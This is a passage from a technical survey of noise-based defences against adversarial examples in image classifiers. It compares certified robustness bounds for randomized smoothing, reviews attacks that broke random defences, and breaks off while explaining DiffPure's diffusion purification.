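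On MNIST, with a noise level of 0.7, STN guaranteed at least 51% accuracy against any perturbation shorter than 1.4. Li and colleagues also compared it with a method by Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), which bounds a network's response to perturbations by linear programming. Wong and colleagues trained either one network or a cascade of several. The l2 lengths are 1.58 for MNIST and 0.14 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

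| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, one network | 88.2% | 43.5% | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 81.4% | 74.6% | 68.8% | 58.7% |
| STN | 98.9% | 69.0% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

The 69.0% on MNIST must come from different settings than the 51%, because under the same settings certified accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation gets longer. STN is far more accurate on clean images than either version of the rival method.

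On MNIST, an l2 length of 1.58 covers every l-infinity attack with a budget of up to 0.056. This is about ten times the largest budget that Zhang and Liang's bound could certify at their noise level of 0.15. The better bound, stronger noise and a network trained for that noise all contribute to the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the certified length covers l-infinity attacks of only about 0.65 grey levels.

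### Other noise distributions and the cost in accuracy

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, extended the Rényi argument to noise from the exponential family. This is a large class of distributions with densities of the form

exp( θ · t(z) − u(θ) + k(z) )

The theorem requires t and k to change gradually with z. Gaussian noise does not meet this condition, because its density depends on the square of z, so that case has a separate proof. The defender can add the noise after any layer of the network. The layers after the noise cannot increase the divergence, so the guarantee depends only on how much the layers before it can magnify a perturbation.

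Pinot and colleagues bound the average loss of accuracy for a single noisy pass, without asking whether the most frequent label changes. If the attack causes a divergence of at most c, and H is the entropy of the label distribution for an image, accuracy falls by at most

1 − e^(−c) · average of e^(−H)

This bound is loose when predictions are uncertain. For a classifier that divides its answers 80 to 20 on every image, the bound allows accuracy to fall by 39 percentage points even if the attacker changes nothing.

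In 2021, Pinot and colleagues added a bound based on the exact total variation distance. Under this bound, accuracy falls by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, which is zero when r is zero. They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so their noise levels and perturbation lengths are twice what they would be on the usual scale of 0 to 1. With a noise level of 0.5 and an l2 budget of 0.5, the loss is at most 38 percentage points. Their CIFAR-10 network was about 82% accurate under this noise, which leaves about 44%, close to the 45% guarantee they report. Their theorem misprints σ² as σ in the Rényi bound, but this does not affect the total variation bound.

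In the 2019 experiments, the networks trained and ran with the same noise, at the following cost in clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Noise level, 0-to-1 scale | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 79.1% | 55.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 80% | 62.5% |

The loss on ImageNet is surprisingly large. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was 67% accurate at a noise level five times as high. Voting over many noisy copies of each image helps, but the difference still suggests that the training in the 2019 experiment was far from optimal.

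Pinot and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 network with PGD, averaging 80 gradients per step, at an l-infinity budget of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 45.6% for an adversarially trained network. But the perturbation can be 6.7σ long at this budget, and the theory gives no guarantee at that length. More steps might also have lowered accuracy further, since it fell from 69.4% after 10 steps to 58.7% after 20. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging many more gradients would weaken the result.

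### The exact bound for Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that a given perturbation harms most, among all those that give the correct label with probability p₁ on noisy copies of the clean image. This approach does not use a divergence.

Among classifiers that give the correct label with probability p₁ under the clean distribution, the worst one gives it with the lowest probability under the attacked distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, this classifier gives the correct label to the noisy images that are most likely under the clean distribution relative to the attacked one.

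For two Gaussians of equal width, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities changes at a constant rate along the line from the clean image to the attacked one, and does not change in any perpendicular direction. The worst region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a plane perpendicular to the perturbation.

For the half-space to have probability p₁, the plane must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p₁) from the clean image. A perturbation of length r moves the centre of the noise towards the plane, so the probability of the correct label falls to

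Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ )

The same argument limits the probability of the wrong label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). The correct label therefore remains the likeliest whenever

r < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

With two labels, the right side is σΦ⁻¹(p₁), or 2.33σ in the example. No larger bound can be proved from the label probabilities alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary at that distance has the same probabilities and changes its label there. Li and colleagues concede that this bound is tighter than theirs, but say its proof depends on the noise being the same in every direction, which makes it hard to extend to other norms.

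Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee whatever the shape of the real boundary.

For the handwritten seven considered earlier, the certified length rises from 0.1125 to 0.143 without Pinsker and to 0.174 with the exact bound.

### How much each step loses

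The table gives the certified length in units of σ for two pairs of label probabilities:

| Method | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| KL with Pinsker | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Total variation | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| KL without Pinsker | 1.80 | 0.67 |
| Rényi, best order | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Exact bound | 2.33 | 0.84 |

With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the bound from KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality is 1.35σ below the exact bound. Pinsker's inequality accounts for about 60% of this shortfall and the KL divergence for the rest. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the shortfall is 0.24σ, and the KL divergence accounts for about 70% of it.

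Total variation gives a stronger guarantee than KL and Rényi divergences for the less confident classifier but a weaker one for the more confident classifier, because it depends only on the difference between two probabilities. Raising the wrong label's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 counts the same as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99, since both differences are 0.49. KL and Rényi divergences depend on ratios, and the first increase is fiftyfold. Gaussian noise makes it very hard for a small perturbation to cause such an increase, so a measure based on ratios gives a stronger guarantee. An increase from 0.2 to 0.5 is only two and a half times, so this advantage mostly disappears.

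As the two probabilities approach each other, the radius certified by total variation approaches the exact bound, while KL and Rényi certify only about 80% of that bound, with or without Pinsker's inequality. KL without Pinsker's inequality certifies a larger radius than total variation once p₁ exceeds about 0.92. Total variation cannot certify a radius larger than 1.35σ, even when the two probabilities are 1 and 0.

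Hayes ranks more divergences in a similar comparison, but two of its formulas need correcting. The KL formula is for noise with variance σ²/2, while the others are for variance σ², so the length it certifies should be √2 times as great. The total variation formula divides the margin by two instead of four. As printed, it would certify 4.65σ in the first column, twice what is possible. Correcting the KL formula changes the ranking. Hayes places the chi-squared divergence above KL, and the Hellinger distance above KL for nearly all values of p₁. After the correction, for two labels, KL equals the chi-squared divergence and is never worse than the Hellinger distance.

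Sampling also limits the certificate. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the correct label, the defender can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99993. The exact bound then certifies a radius of 3.8σ, and certifying a larger radius at the same confidence level requires more samples.

Hayes tested how conservative the KL certificates are by attacking 400 CIFAR-10 images with PGD, averaging 1,000 gradients per step. The attack found adversarial examples at 2 to 2.5 times the certified length. With Hayes's number of samples, replacing KL with the exact bound would make a two-label certificate only 1.25 to 1.33 times as long. The rest of the gap must come from the attack missing the nearest adversarial example, or from the real classifier being more robust than the worst one with the same probabilities.

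That difference can be large. In the earlier example, an image lies between two parallel boundaries, each at distance 1. With a noise level of 1, KL with Pinsker certifies a length of 0.37 and the exact bound certifies 0.48, but the smoothed classifier keeps its label up to a distance of 0.93. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) note in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that the certified region can be arbitrarily small compared with the best possible one. They enlarge the certified region without changing the noise, by using more information about the smoothed classifier than its label probabilities.

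### One family of divergences

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, developed a general method that covers many kinds of noise and most of the measures above. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(q/p) ]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation. The Rényi divergence is not itself an f-divergence, but it increases with the f-divergence for f(u) = u^α − 1, so it imposes the same limit.

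The method gives each noisy image a score of +1 if the classifier returns the correct label, −1 if it returns a particular wrong label and 0 otherwise. It then finds the lowest average score under any distribution whose divergence from the clean image's distribution is within the limit. If this minimum is positive for every wrong label, the prediction is certified. Although there are infinitely many such distributions, convex optimization finds the minimum efficiently.

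The hockey-stick divergence, named after the shape of its f, connects PixelDP, total variation and the exact bound. For λ of at least 1, it is

H_λ = max over events A of ( Q(A) − λ · P(A) )

If A is the event that the classifier makes an error, then

error under attack ≤ λ · error on the clean image + H_λ

This is PixelDP's inequality, with λ in place of eᵃ and H_λ in place of b. With λ = 1, H_λ is the total variation distance. The best λ gives the exact bound. In the example, at a length of 2.33σ, the best λ is about 15 and H_λ is 0.35, so the error under attack is at most 15 × 0.01 + 0.35, or 0.5. PixelDP's formula only covers values of a up to 1, where λ is 2.7. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best λ is about 1.4, which is close to 1, so total variation does well there.

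*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) offers another way to connect these results, using maximal relative Rényi divergence. This approach works for different norms and does not require a particular type of noise.

The other measures remain useful because proving the exact bound requires ranking every possible noisy input by the ratio of the two densities. This is easy for Gaussian noise on an image but can be very hard for a more complicated random procedure. KL divergence requires no such ranking, and its chain rule makes it possible to add up the effects of several random steps.

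Recent uses of these divergences are mostly in such settings. *CRFL* (2021) defends against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker manipulates training so that a hidden trigger later controls the model's output. It adds noise to the parameters of a model that many participants train together, and derives a certificate from the KL divergence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) applies the general method to attackers who alter the training data. It argues that the Neyman–Pearson approach is practical only for simple noise, and that every change to the noise or the attacker's powers requires a new derivation by hand. It aims to construct the certification conditions automatically.

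### The limit in high dimensions

The exact bound does little for l-infinity certificates on large images. Since an l-infinity budget of ε allows a length of ε√d, the certifiable budget with two labels is

ε = σΦ⁻¹(p₁) / √d

With p₁ = 0.99 and Zhang and Liang's noise levels, this limit is about 0.012 on MNIST and 0.14 grey levels on ImageNet. Both are more than twice the limits from KL divergence with Pinsker's inequality, but the ImageNet limit is still well below one grey level.

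Changing the shape of the noise does not help much either. Suppose the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, drawn from any distribution. If a classifier compares the sum of all d pixel values with a threshold, the noise gives that sum a standard deviation of σ√d. When d is large, the sum is close to normally distributed, whatever the shape of the noise on each pixel. If the classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies, the threshold is 2.33σ√d away from the average sum. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the same direction shifts the sum by dε and reaches the threshold at ε = 2.33σ/√d, the same limit as for Gaussian noise. Any certificate that has to hold for every classifier is therefore subject to this limit.

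Hayes cites three 2020 papers by Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues that also show that randomized smoothing may be unable to give useful l-infinity guarantees. Kumar and colleagues studied generalized Gaussian noise and the lp norms, which take the p-th root of the sum of the absolute pixel changes, each raised to the power p. The certified length falls in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of pixels. This factor is constant when p is 2 and approaches the 1/√d of the l-infinity norm as p grows.

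Hayes considered whether a large but finite p could approximate the l-infinity norm. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, p would have to be about 1.35 million for the lp region to fill 99% of the l-infinity region's volume. Hayes's certificates shrink towards zero as p grows, unless the noise grows without limit.

For the same photograph, with the common budget of 8/255 and p₁ = 0.99, the exact bound requires a noise level of about 5.2, which is more than five times the range from black to white.

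## What stronger attacks did to noise defences

The guarantees described so far hold only for perturbations much smaller than the ones researchers usually test. For larger perturbations, the evidence for a noise defence is its performance under actual attacks. Unpredictability alone protects little, although many designers expected it to frustrate attackers. The attacker cannot predict the next draw of the noise, but the probability of each label across draws is fixed for a given image and noise level. The attacker only has to find a perturbation that makes the correct label unlikely across those draws.

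### Attacks on the average

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose robustness to white-box attacks had been claimed but not proved. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Three of the broken defences used randomness, but none simply added Gaussian noise, so the results are about randomness in general. Stochastic activation pruning sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random, and its designers had tested it against a single gradient step based on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of a longer attack, which cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

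In the original tests of random resizing and padding, the strongest attack used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions and left the network 32.8% accurate. An attack using many more sizes and positions was dismissed as "computationally impossible". The original attack had overfitted to its fixed set. EOT, which samples new ones at every step, reduced accuracy to 0%.

Guo and colleagues proposed random cropping and two methods that rebuild parts of an image at random, and they considered it particularly important to keep the random draws secret. EOT, combined with BPDA where the defence had no gradient, reduced the accuracy of their strongest defence to 0% as well. The attacks worked consistently across random draws. Even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, random resizing had an accuracy of 0%, and activation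 pruning stayed below 10%.

Sharad and colleagues tested random cropping, their own Randomized Squeezing and a single-pass version of Cao and Gong's region-based classification. Noise appeared to work very well against grey-box attacks. On ImageNet, nine such attacks reduced the undefended network's average accuracy to 2.8%. Rounding each channel to five bits raised this to 30.6%, and adding uniform noise of up to 0.1 before rounding raised it to 68.0%. Noise alone gave 67.8%, so rounding added little to it, but noise alone also lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.7% to 64%.

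White-box attacks defeated all three defences, but randomness made the attacks harder. On 100 ImageNet images, the attack gave a randomly chosen wrong label a probability of 0.8 within 20 steps when the defence was not random. Against random cropping, it took 20 to 50 steps to reach even 0.6, depending on the size of the crops. Against region-based classification, it took 35 steps with noise of up to 0.1 and 100 with noise of up to 0.2. A confident wrong answer also required a larger perturbation, with a normalized l2 length above 0.035 at the higher noise level, compared with less than 0.02 without randomness.

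Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough when the attacker has little time or must keep the perturbation small. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument about time, because they don't consider a defence that takes ten seconds to break more robust than one that takes one second. The argument about perturbation size is better, because attackers are usually limited by a perturbation budget, and here noise raised the perturbation length an attack needed by at least three quarters.

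### Small steps instead of averaging

To find out whether attackers need the costly averaging in EOT, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran five published attacks with a single gradient per step:

| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
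| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

K-winners-take-all and statistical detection are not random classifiers of the usual kind. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values inside the network and involves no randomness, but the published attack on it averaged over random perturbations to get a usable gradient. Statistical detection adds Gaussian noise to an image and flags the image as adversarial if the prediction is unusually stable.

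Only these two defences took more attack steps to break than before. Breaking them and random cropping also required smaller steps, a hundred times smaller for cropping. Random resizing took a fifth of the original number of steps to break.

Small steps work because PGD sees a new draw each time. The random parts of successive gradients tend to cancel, and the part they share adds up. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems that makes this more precise. After T steps, the error is of the order of

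1/T + s/√T

where s measures how much the gradient estimates vary. Averaging m draws per step divides s by √m, so the second term becomes s/√(mT) and depends only on the total number of gradients. A thousand steps with one draw each therefore suppress the noise as well as a hundred steps with ten draws.

Attacking a neural network is a non-convex problem, and EOT does help when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked the ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on Gaussian noise, trying to force a chosen wrong label with a budget of 8/255. At a noise level of 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough. At 0.5, a hundred steps with ten noise draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a thousand steps with one draw. Both rates are far below those in the table, but part of the difference may come from the networks' training, and forcing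 a particular label is harder than causing any error.

### A better attack on random transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), proposed by Raff and colleagues in 2019, applies a random sequence of image transformations, including several kinds of noise, blurring and compression. Some of these transformations have no useful gradient, so the original evaluation used neural networks trained to imitate them. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used the imitation networks, but fell to 36.5% when it treated every transformation as if it did nothing, and to 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they exist.

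They then tuned a similar defence to be as robust as possible, using only transformations with gradients. The budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The new attack differs from PGD with EOT in three ways. It averages the network's raw scores before computing the loss, which makes the gradient vary less from draw to draw. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it combines several running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory. On Imagenette, the running averages alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together reduced it to 51%.

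On CIFAR-10, the new attack gained only four percentage points over PGD with EOT, so PGD with EOT does not always overstate robustness by much. The defence was still less robust than ordinary adversarial training, which reached 45% to 47% accuracy. Training the random defence on the new attack raised its accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training, which ran for 50 steps although the full attack needs more than a thousand to level off.

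RandDisc may also be less robust than reported, because Zhang and Liang's attack approximated its gradient and may therefore have been too weak. The attack used only ten steps on ImageNet, which is another reason to treat the accuracies for RandDisc and plain noise as upper limits.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that suggest an attack failed because it had no usable gradient: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attacker without access to the model beats one with access, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, allowing perturbations of any size does not bring the success rate to 100%, and allowing much larger perturbations barely raises it. Dong and Mao's sliding-window defence showed the last of these signs.

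For random defences, Gao and colleagues advise tuning the steps of ordinary PGD before trying EOT. They compare attacks by the total number of gradients rather than the number of steps, because each step may use anywhere from one draw to a thousand.

AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, is poorly suited to testing random defences. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that each attack usually stops at the first wrong answer, which a random classifier may give because of a single unlucky draw. They tested each finished adversarial example ten times with new random draws. They also recommend that future defences use only transformations with exact gradients, so that evaluators can attack them properly.

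### Noise in one dimension

Gao and colleagues also argue that noise protects a classifier only as long as the noise causes errors. Their example has two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1. Each input is a number drawn from a normal distribution centred on its label, with standard deviation 1, and the classifier returns the input's sign. The attacker can move an input by up to ε towards the other class.

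The defender adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. This moves the inputs to the right by 1 on average, so retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1. The defender then takes a majority vote over many draws of the noise. Because the noise is symmetric around its mean, the vote is +1 exactly when the original input is above 0, which is the same rule the original classifier used.

Without noise, the classifier labels a share Φ(1) of clean inputs correctly and Φ(1 − ε) of attacked ones. Noise raises the variance of each class from 1 to 2, so after retraining the shares are Φ(1/√2) and Φ((1 − ε)/√2). For a budget of 0.5, the results are:

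| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Under attack, as a share of those correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, old threshold | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the last column as their measure of robustness. By that measure, noise helps, and retraining and voting then remove the gain. Measured over all inputs, however, noise lowers accuracy under attack, and retraining and voting restore it. The last column rises only because noise reduces accuracy proportionally more on clean inputs than on attacked ones. A classifier that always answers +1 would score 100% in that column even though it would be right half the time.

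Their theorem, that robustness falls as the classifier adapts to the noise, assumes a budget of 1. At that budget, the attacked classifier is right on exactly 50% of inputs, with or without noise and wherever the threshold is. The fall in robustness they prove therefore comes entirely from dividing this 50% by a higher clean accuracy.

The example also differs from most noise defences, which use noise with mean zero and so never misplace the threshold. The sign rule is already the best possible classifier for this problem, even under attack, so it had no weakness for noise to repair, unlike a neural network that changes its answer because of an invisible perturbation.

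### Trained networks under noise

To test the argument on real networks, Gao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers before and after training them on noisy images. The attack ran for 100 steps with 20 draws each, had a budget of 8/255 and always aimed for the same wrong label:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
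| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

At every noise level, the attack succeeded more often after the network had been trained to handle the noise. But the low success rates before that training don't help a defender, because a network that is 12.3% accurate on ten classes is close to guessing, and an attacker has no need to change its answers.

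Among the networks trained on noise, the attack's success rate fell from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise increased, while clean accuracy fell by 27 points. Training on noise and adding it at test time therefore still made this attack harder, but the table doesn't separate the two effects. An attack that accepted any wrong label would probably have succeeded more often.

The results on Imagenette were similar, but worse for BaRT. Once the network had adapted to BaRT's random transformations, the attack succeeded nearly every time against up to six of them. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, forcing a chosen label was almost impossible before training and much easier afterwards, though the noise still gave some protection.

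### When voting changes the classifier

In the one-dimensional example, voting restores the original classifier because there is only one threshold. Suppose instead that a network gives the correct label everywhere except between 0.2 and 0.3, and that the clean input is 0. Without noise, an attacker who can move the input by 0.25 always succeeds. With a noise level of 0.5, at most 8% of the noisy copies land in that range, wherever the attacker moves the input, so the majority vote is always correct.

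*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) shows the same effect in the rectified linear unit, a basic component of neural networks that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. At an input of 0, the unit returns 0, but its average output under noise of level σ is about 0.4σ. Averaging rounds off the corner in the unit's graph at 0, and a network contains many units with this corner.

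The certificates for smoothed classifiers are consistent with both examples. In Gao and colleagues' example, the exact bound certifies the distance from the input to the threshold, and the classifier was already robust up to that distance without noise. In the strip example, the bound certifies a distance of 0.74, although the original network made an error at 0.2. Gao and colleagues accept that randomized smoothing remains a valid way to certify a prediction. Their example shows only that voting does not always add robustness.

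### Repeated tries

If a random classifier gives a wrong answer with probability p on each query, an attacker who submits the same image n times gets at least one wrong answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 queries and 99% after 500. With a single noisy pass per query, the attacker may not even need a perturbation, because the same image can get different labels on different queries, which can't happen with a deterministic classifier. The network labels the handwritten seven from the earlier example correctly on 85% of noisy copies, so ten queries have an 80% chance of producing at least one wrong label.

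An attacker can resubmit the same image until random noise produces a mistake, which Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. This matters when an attacker can easily make many queries and needs only one success, for example to get a forbidden image past a filter. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary voting, which draws new noise for each query, with a version that reuses the same noise. The two have the same expected accuracy on a single try, but ordinary voting was less robust to repeated tries at every number of votes they tested, including the 100 that Cohen and colleagues had used. Fixed noise prevents an attacker from gaining by resubmitting an identical image, but the attacker can still try different ones.

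They also ran PGD against random and fixed-noise versions of three defences. The first takes a vote over predictions on noisy copies of the image, and its two versions were equally robust once each prediction used about five copies. The second adds noise and then adjusts the image until the network scores it as typical of its training data. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to this defence. The third, diffusion purification, adds noise and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed draw, 83% when it alternated between two fixed draws, and 88% again with three.

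Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mainly from the averaging or the denoising, since it remains when the randomness is removed. The evidence is strong for voting and weaker for diffusion purification, where using a single fixed noise draw lowered measured robustness by 21 percentage points. Part of that drop may be a real loss of robustness, because an attacker can tailor a perturbation to one known draw. The rest may reflect an overestimate of robustness under random noise, if the changing noise kept PGD from finding perturbations that exist.

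Fixing the noise also voids the certificate for voting, because the certificate depends on the attacker not knowing the noise draws. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixed noise should therefore be easier to attack in principle, but they found no difference in experiments with five or more copies.

They advise avoiding randomness where possible, and otherwise testing a deterministic version alongside the random one. A deterministic classifier also allows a direct search for adversarial examples. They checked a grid of points in small slices of the space around an image, each with one to six dimensions. On an undefended network, PGD from one starting point found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On the k-winners-take-all defence, PGD found 63% and the grid 95%, which showed that the defence hides adversarial examples from gradients without removing them.

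### Attackers who see only the outputs

Noise is more useful against an attacker who can query the model but cannot look inside it. Such an attacker has no gradient and often estimates one from differences. It takes a random direction u, moves the image a small distance μ along it and measures how the score f changes:

g = u · ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise of level σ to each query. The attacker estimates the gradient by comparing the model's scores for an image and a slightly changed copy, called a probe. Each query gets different noise, so the difference between the two scores reflects both the attacker's change and the two noise draws. When the changes are small, a probe of size μ typically shifts the score by μ times the length of the gradient,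 and the noise contributes √2·σ times the same length. The error in the estimate is therefore about √2·σ/μ times the signal, so even faint noise can hide the effect of a small probe.

A white-box attacker avoids this problem by using backpropagation to compute the gradient at each noisy image directly, without subtracting two scores and dividing by a small number. Faint noise barely changes this gradient.

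Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with (σ/μ + √2/2)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about six times as high when σ equals μ and fifteen times as high when σ is twice μ. An upper bound does not prove that an attacker needs that many queries, so their evidence of an actual slowdown comes from experiments. Combining noise with adversarial training raised robust accuracy by up to 23.1% against Square Attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that lower the score.

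The attacker can respond to the noise by using a larger probe to estimate the gradient. With the noise level σ and the probe size μ both at 0.01, one attack of this kind almost never failed, and Qin and colleagues criticize earlier work for overlooking this response. But a larger probe gives a less accurate estimate of the gradient. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 22.8% and 25.7%. The defender therefore wants more noise than the attacker can match, and Qin and colleagues briefly retrain the network on noisy images so that it can tolerate more noise.

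Very little noise is needed compared with the white-box setting. Byun and colleagues measured its cost on networks without retraining:

| Noise level | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 0.02 | 87.6% | 73.9% |

Byun and colleagues report that small Gaussian input noise hinders eight attacks, including four that use only the predicted label. Label-only attacks often work close to the boundary between two labels, where faint noise can flip the prediction and mislead the search. This effect does not depend on overlap between the input distributions. On CIFAR-10, with a noise level of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between those distributions can reach about 15,000 nats. Byun and colleagues agree that small noise does not stop white-box attacks.

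An attacker can also repeat each query and average the scores. The noise falls only with the square root of the number of repeats, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many queries. Byun and colleagues add, correctly, that the average may differ from the score of the network without noise. This hardly hinders the attacker, who has to fool the noisy classifier, because the average describes how that classifier behaves.

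Voting weakens this kind of protection. Qin and colleagues note that averaging many noisy copies per query gives the attacker a steadier answer and hence a better estimate of the gradient. The votes that make a certificate possible therefore also average out the noise for the attacker, using the defender's computation.

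## Adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model

Noise strong enough to hinder a white-box attack usually ruins the accuracy of a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. Diffusion purification avoids this by adding the noise and then removing it with a second network before the image reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, and justified it with a theorem about the KL divergence. DiffPure resembles the denoising autoencoder that Gu and Rigazio tried in 2014, but it first adds its own noise and uses a far better denoiser.

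### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a generative network that turns pure noise into realistic images. It is trained to reverse a forward process that gradually adds Gaussian noise to an image as time t runs from 0 to 1. DiffPure runs the forward process only up to a chosen time t*, then uses the network to reverse it back to t = 0.

The forward step has a simple formula:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · w, where α = exp( −∫ β(s) ds ) from 0 to t*

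Here w is standard Gaussian noise and β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise at time s. As t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades while the noise gets stronger.

To remove the noise, the network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which points towards more likely images. The defender takes many small steps back to time 0, each following the score and adding a little fresh noise. An unchanged classifier then labels the result.

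For CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. In the usual schedule, which Lee and Kim also use in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, which makes α about 0.896. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the pixel scale of −1 to 1 that these models normally use. After correcting for the lost contrast, this is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.34 to the original image, or 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1. Zhang and Liang used almost as much noise on MNIST.

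### A theorem about two populations

Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after diffusion to time t, and qₜ the distribution of adversarial images after the same treatment. Theorem 3.1 of Nie and colleagues states that KL(pₜ‖qₜ) falls as t increases, unless the two distributions are already equal. The proof also gives the rate:

d/dt KL(pₜ‖qₜ) = −½ · g(t)² · F(pₜ‖qₜ)

The squared noise rate g(t)² equals β(t) in DiffPure. F is the Fisher divergence, the average squared distance between the scores of the two distributions:

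F(pₜ‖qₜ) = average over pₜ of ‖∇log pₜ − ∇log qₜ‖²

The proof starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under a steady drift and random noise. Nie and colleagues apply it to both populations and insert the results into the time derivative of the KL integral. They then integrate by parts, assuming that the densities are smooth and decay quickly. The drift terms cancel because both populations undergo the same drift. The remaining noise term is a negative multiple of the average squared difference between the two scores, so the divergence cannot rise.

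Nie and colleagues infer from this that, at some time t*, the divergence is small enough and the noise has "washed out" the perturbations.

### What the theorem explains

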